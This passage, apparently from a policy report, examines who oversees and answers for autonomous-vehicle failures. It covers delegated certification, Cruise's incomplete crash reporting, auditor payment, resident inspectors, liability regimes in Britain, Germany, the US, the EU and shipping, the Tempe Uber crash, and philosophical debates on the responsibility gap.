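The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar view of the structure in a 2021 audit. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The arrangement at Boeing did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe, and people died", Good Morning America reported.

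The problem extended beyond Boeing. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test General Electric engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing them to pass the same tests. He would not have qualified even as an "independent person" under IEC 61508.

Delegation is useful because a manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any outside inspector, and the FAA would need far more staff to do all the work itself. But the representatives need to be able to report directly to the regulator, and they need protection from managers who dislike what they report. Regulators' own employees are not always independent either. The House committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

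### What Cruise left out

Even a fully independent outside body can miss something if the company controls what it sees. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, and it then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

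Cruise briefed several agencies the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) filed with the California commission. The staff who gave the briefings planned to play the full video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. The firm found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting media reports that their car had caused the accident.

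Cruise sent NHTSA the video that day, but also a written report that omitted the dragging. It did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. Nobody had told the paralegal who filed that report to add the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It also had to set up a safety compliance program and report on it annually for three years.

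Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and records. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but could not be certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV. It could tell which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that showed the car had moved. With better access logs, the firm could have answered both questions in minutes.

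Regulators can protect themselves fairly easily. They should get the original files instead of watching them over a video call, and require a written account of everything the vehicle did up to its final stop. An auditor who compares the company's internal messages with its report to the regulator would also have a good chance of catching an omission like this one.

### Who pays, and what the public sees

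Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors may lose clients if they are too strict, and may never face consequences for being lenient. Waymo itself announced TÜV SÜD's conclusions, in a statement that also quoted a TÜV SÜD director praising this kind of work.

The best evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Half the plants hired their own environmental auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less. The experiment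 changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a safety case, where an auditor can be lenient without writing down a false number.

An investigation that a company pays for can still be harsh, as Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise was. But Cruise was under pressure that Waymo did not face when it commissioned its audits. Cruise had already lost its permit when it commissioned the investigation, so a flattering report would have done it little good. A judge had also ordered Cruise to file the report, and the Justice Department counted its publication in Cruise's favor.

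Regulators could copy the Gujarat arrangement by collecting a fee from each operator and assigning it an approved auditor at random. The operator would still pay for the audit but could not switch to a more agreeable firm the following year. There may be too few qualified auditors to do this now. If so, the regulator could at least approve the operator's choice and require a new auditor every few years.

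Publishing audit results is a cheaper remedy. Waymo has published an account of its audits but not the reports, so outsiders do not know how many problems TÜV SÜD found or what it left out of the scope. After the blackout, Waymo first claimed that its stoppage data were confidential, then released that day's figures while reserving the right to keep others secret. Companies have fair reasons to withhold some details, such as security weaknesses and employees' names, but not an audit's scope, the standard used, the number and seriousness of the findings, or who paid.

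### Inspectors who stay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at US nuclear plants since the late 1970s, traditionally at least two per site. They have offices at the plant, can walk through it at any time and attend its daily meetings. Robotaxi companies have no resident inspectors at their remote centers.

A resident inspector would see far more than a visiting auditor. An inspector who worked 220 of a center's 1,095 shifts a year would have a 36% chance of being present for at least one of two serious surges. The inspector could also study the logs of the other shifts the next morning, before the company had prepared an account of them. In the Cruise case, an inspector with access to the incident records could have learned of the dragging without relying on a video call.

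One objection to stationing inspectors on site is that, after years among the same people, they may come to share their views. The NRC reduces this risk by limiting how long each inspector may stay at a site, but it loses some of the knowledge they have built up there. Another objection is that inspectors are in short supply, and one stationed in Michigan is not available to examine a new design. Waymo also has agents in the Philippines, where an American inspector could work only with the company's consent or under a condition in its permit.

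A nuclear reactor justifies full-time inspectors because a single accident could be catastrophic, but a remote assistance center for 100 cars probably does not. For small fleets, a regulator could get most of the benefit from live access to the queue of assistance requests and unannounced visits on nights when trouble is likely, such as during a big storm or on the Fourth of July. A full-time inspector makes more sense once one center serves thousands of cars across many cities, because a failure there can block roads in all of them at once. The operator should pay for the inspector through a fee to the regulator, and the regulator should choose the inspector.

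## Who answers for an accident?

Auditors and inspectors do most of their work before anything goes wrong. After an accident, people ask who was responsible, and in law that can mean four different things:

- **Duty to prevent harm:** Who had to keep the system safe?
- **Criminal guilt:** Whom may the state punish?
- **Civil liability:** Who has to compensate the victim, even if they did nothing wrong?
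- **Duty to report:** Who has to tell the authorities, and how soon?

Different parties can bear different responsibilities for the same accident. Suppose a delivery robot's brakes fail and the robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. The maker may have had a duty to design better brakes, while the owner's insurer pays the hospital bill. A mechanic who signed for a brake check that never took place may have committed a crime, and the company running the fleet may have to report the accident. Cruise paid its criminal fine for a false report about a crash, not for the crash itself.

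### Britain's developer and operator

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides a driver's responsibilities between two roles, and one company could hold both. The "authorised self-driving entity", normally the developer, has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. On journeys with nobody ready to drive, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

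As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. *Automated Vehicles Act*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, calls the act light on detail because later regulations must fill in much of the scheme. One open question is who answers for wrong advice from a remote assistant. The assistant would probably work for the operator, but the developer's software would have accepted the advice.

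The UK Parliament act protects a person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The protection generally ends once the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. If the car runs a red light while the person is protected, nobody else is guilty of the offense in their place. The government can instead suspend the vehicle's authorization, even after a single traffic violation.

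The act's toughest criminal penalties are for giving the government false information relevant to safety or withholding required information. A company that does either commits an offense unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. An individual convicted of this offense faces up to five years in prison. A separate, aggravated offense applies if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Strict rules are sensible here because a regulator depends on the company's own data.

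Officials can also require a company to take all reasonable steps to produce a worker for interview, even one with no other connection to the United Kingdom, such as a remote assistant in the Philippines. Prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against the worker, with exceptions such as charges of giving false information. An assistant who is less afraid of prosecution is more likely to admit guessing.

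Victims do not have to wait for fault to be decided. Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) explains that, under a 2018 act, insurers pay other road users first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

### Germany's owner, maker and supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act divides the duty to prevent harm among the vehicle's owner, its maker, and the technical supervisor, whose duties an earlier section described. The owner, meaning the person or company that keeps the vehicle and pays for its use, must maintain it and arrange for technical supervision. The maker must show that the electronics and radio link are secure, offer training to the people who will operate the vehicle, and report any tampering it discovers.

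The owner is liable to victims even if not at fault. Liability for deaths and injuries is limited to €10 million per accident, twice the usual amount for a car. The owner's insurance must also cover the supervisor. A victim who sues the supervisor personally has to prove negligence, whereas an ordinary driver who is sued has to disprove it.

Criminal guilt works differently, because German courts can convict only human beings. Authorities can fine a company, but prosecutors cannot charge it with homicide. They could charge a supervisor who carelessly approved a fatal maneuver, or an engineer whose negligence they could prove. The supervisor is much easier to identify, since the log records who approved the maneuver.

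### California and Texas

Since 2017, Texas traffic law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. In California, if the driver's seat is empty, the operator is whoever causes the technology to engage. In a robotaxi, that could arguably be a passenger who taps "start ride".

Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to give the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The department can use the notice as a record when it reviews the company's permit, but the notice is not an ordinary ticket and carries no fixed fine.

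Texas began requiring state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) mentions licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight, and links the new rules to robotaxis that had blocked first responders.

Who compensates a victim depends on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, not on any of these rules. An employer normally pays for an employee's carelessness at work, but a company may dispute that it is liable for an assistant who works for a contractor. The victim may have to sue the developer, the fleet owner and the contractor together and let them argue over their shares, which could take years.

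Federal rules govern some crash reporting. Under an NHTSA order amended in June 2025, companies must report the more serious crashes involving automated driving systems within five days.

### The ship's master

The IMO's MASS Code makes the master responsible for a ship even when working from a center on land. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) stresses that the master must be genuinely able to intervene, not just be named in a document. The country where the ship is registered must certify the remote center.

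Tying responsibility to control in this way is fair, but a master on land still depends on other people's software, maintenance and radio links. Under ordinary maritime law, the shipowner usually pays for an accident if the crew was negligent, and the code doesn't change that.

Criminal cases could be awkward. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the master's own country may prosecute the master after a collision on the high seas. If a Filipino master in a Norwegian control center commanded a ship registered in Liberia, Norway would have the control room, the logs and the witnesses, but apparently no right to bring charges. Governments agreed to that rule in 1982, when they could assume the master was on board.

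### The European Union's two laws

The EU's AI Act covers the duty to prevent harm. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Two articles divide human oversight between the company that develops the system and the organization that uses it:

- Article 14 is for the developer, or "provider". It must design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.
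- Article 26 is for the user, or "deployer". It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents.

For the AI that adjusts a chlorine dose, the vendor would have to build a working stop control, and the waterworks would have to give the night shift the training and authority to use it. A waterworks that developed its own model would have both sets of duties. Whether a dosing model counts as a safety component is debatable, since its main job is to run the process.

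These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the start date for critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). These articles mostly do not cover road vehicles, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval laws.

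The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

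An injured cyclist could find it very hard to prove a defect in a learned model. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and a court must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company may then try to disprove the defect.

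The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Remote assistance might qualify, since some cars cannot continue without it. But the answers come from a person, and it is unclear whether courts will call that a digital service. If they do, someone harmed by a wrong answer could claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence.

### The crash in Tempe

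On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

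| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
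| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognizes an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looks up shortly afterward |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez turns the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The sensors had detected her in time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for jaywalking, although they trained operators to expect it.

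Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software was not allowed to brake hard just to soften the impact. If the car had braked at its permitted maximum as soon as it recognized the emergency, and the brakes had taken full effect immediately, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph.

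Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results probably overstate how well the system would have worked. But independent tests also found that it could avoid such a collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

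#### What Vasquez was doing

While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The account on her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

Her lawyers later said instead that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Either way, she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash.

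#### What Uber had done

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew in each test car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator took over the second operator's job of recording unusual events.

The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators using phones against the rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Uber therefore knew that operators were becoming distracted, but still removed the colleague who might have told them to put the phone away.

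The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings concern safety and do not assign legal blame, and federal law prevents anyone from using the report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

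Visual Expert argues that naming Vasquez contradicts the board's own analysis, which emphasized how badly people supervise automation. The criticism has some merit, since the board wrote that humans are "very poor" at this task. But Vasquez repeatedly looked at a phone, which goes beyond the gradual loss of attention that researchers would expect in anyone.

#### Who paid and who was punished

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon afterward, Fortune (2019) reported, so no court decided the civil claim.

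The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber and passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, concluded in a letter of March 4 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, which makes the decision difficult to assess. Arizona law allows prosecutors to charge a company, for example when a senior manager recklessly tolerates a crime. Polk returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

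Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment on July 28, 2023. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records three years of supervised probation from that date and leaves open whether the offense would ultimately be a felony or a misdemeanor.

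One of Vasquez's lawyers told the court that "there's responsibility involving everybody here", including the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg, 12News reported. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

#### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could know and control how it would behave. The maker of an ordinary machine usually can, but a learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. When it causes harm, nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

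This fits the Tempe crash poorly. People chose to make the software discard Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her label, delay braking and ignore jaywalking, even though nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels it gave her. Uber reversed these choices within months, and in its simulation the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

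The argument would be stronger for a car driven entirely by one learned model, since nobody could identify a faulty rule. Even then, its maker would know that it makes unpredictable mistakes. A dog's owner cannot predict whom it will bite but can still decide whether to use a leash. Similarly, people can be responsible for choosing to put such a car on the road without a reliable backup.

#### Elish's moral crumple zone

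The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite problem, that people blame somebody too readily. In what she called a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the accident takes the blame despite having had only limited control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

Tempe seems to be a clear example. A court punished only the operator, Vasquez, who had not designed the software, switched off the Volvo's automatic braking or decided to work without a colleague. But she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to react, and she broke a rule she knew. It was reasonable to blame her for that, but unfair to hold only her criminally responsible.

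Elish's idea applies better to the remote agent in the Austin school bus case, if people blame that agent for the whole incident. The agent had a few seconds to answer a badly worded question by looking at a screen, and could not steer or brake.

#### Holding organizations responsible

Other philosophers think blaming the organization closes most of the gap. Philip Pettit argues that a group can be responsible in its own right if it faces a choice that matters morally, has the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and controls which one it takes.

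Uber's division meets all these conditions for its decision to use one operator per car. The decision affected the risk to people on the road. The company had evidence of phone use and could draw on decades of research into complacency. It could also have kept the second operator, as it showed by bringing one back after the crash. On Pettit's account, there was no responsibility gap in Tempe, because the division was responsible even though nobody prosecuted it.

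Courts can punish organizations for deaths. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment started. But a company cannot go to prison, and shareholders may pay the fine for managers' decisions. An organization may also be sold or cease to exist. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora in early 2021, more than two years before Vasquez's plea.

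This reply still explains the Tempe crash best, provided it means that the company was responsible as well as the individual. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by looking up, but Uber had several ways to prevent it that would also have protected people from other distracted operators.

### One wrong answer from a distant assistant

Suppose low sun hides the color of a traffic light from a robotaxi. The car stops and sends a query to a remote assistant in another country. The assistant answers "green", and the car enters the junction on red and kills a cyclist. In the Waymo mishap that Koopman mentioned, an assistant also told a car the color of a light.

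Investigators find that the picture on the assistant's screen was four seconds old and that the screen displayed no warning of the delay. One company developed the car and the screen, and another runs the fleet and employs the assistant. An auditor had noticed the missing warning but called it minor. The regulator had issued the permit without asking about delays. The developer had also left two similar near misses out of a legally required safety report.

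| Party | Duty to prevent harm | Criminal guilt | Civil liability | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Show the picture's age; have the car check the answer against cross traffic | Possible for the omitted near misses, and for the death if its failures were gross | Likely, for a defective product | The crash, and the near misses before it |
| Operator | Train and staff the center; follow up the auditor's finding | Possible if managers knew of the danger and ignored it | Likely, as owner or employer | The crash; it must also preserve the logs |
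| Assistant | Look carefully, and say when the picture is unclear | Unlikely here, because the picture was misleading | Possible, but the employer normally pays | Tell the employer promptly and truthfully |
| Auditor | Grade the missing warning correctly | Only for something like a knowingly false certificate | Possible if careless, depending on the country | Usually to the client only |
| Regulator | Ask about delays before issuing the permit | Very unlikely | Rare, because governments often have immunity | Publish what it learns and warn other operators |

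Most of the responsibility here belongs to the developer, which could have fixed the screen for every assistant at once. If the picture had been current and the assistant had answered without looking at it, the assistant would bear much more of the blame. The operator would still have to explain why one careless answer could send a car through a red light.

Auditors can be sued for negligence. In 2021 a French appeals court found the certification company TÜV Rheinland negligent over breast implants whose maker had secretly used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had certified the maker's quality system but not the implants.

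The answers also change with the place of the accident. The British row assumes that the 2024 act is fully in force.

| Place | Who answers for the red light | Who pays the family first | Could a company be guilty of the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Nobody as a driver; the developer may lose its authorization | The vehicle's insurer | Yes, if senior management's failures were gross |
| Germany | Probably the supervisor, if the approval was careless; the owner and maker for breaches of their own duties | The owner's insurer | No, only individuals |
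| California | The company that receives the notice of noncompliance | Whoever settles or loses in court | Yes |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system | Whoever settles or loses in court | Yes |

In Germany, the family could also claim from the maker under the new directive if the car reached the market after December 9, 2026. On a ship, the master would have overall responsibility even if a junior operator had given the wrong answer.

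The laws differ most in how they treat the assistant. German law names the supervisor as a participant with legal duties, and prosecutors can charge that person when they cannot charge the company. British officials could ask the operator to make the assistant available for an interview, but generally could not use the answers to prosecute that person. Texas holds the system's owner responsible for following traffic rules regardless of what the assistant said, and leaves the assistant's own guilt to ordinary criminal law. A Texas prosecutor could charge an assistant in Michigan fairly easily but would have to extradite one from the Philippines, so assistants who made the same mistake could face very different risks depending on which center took the request.
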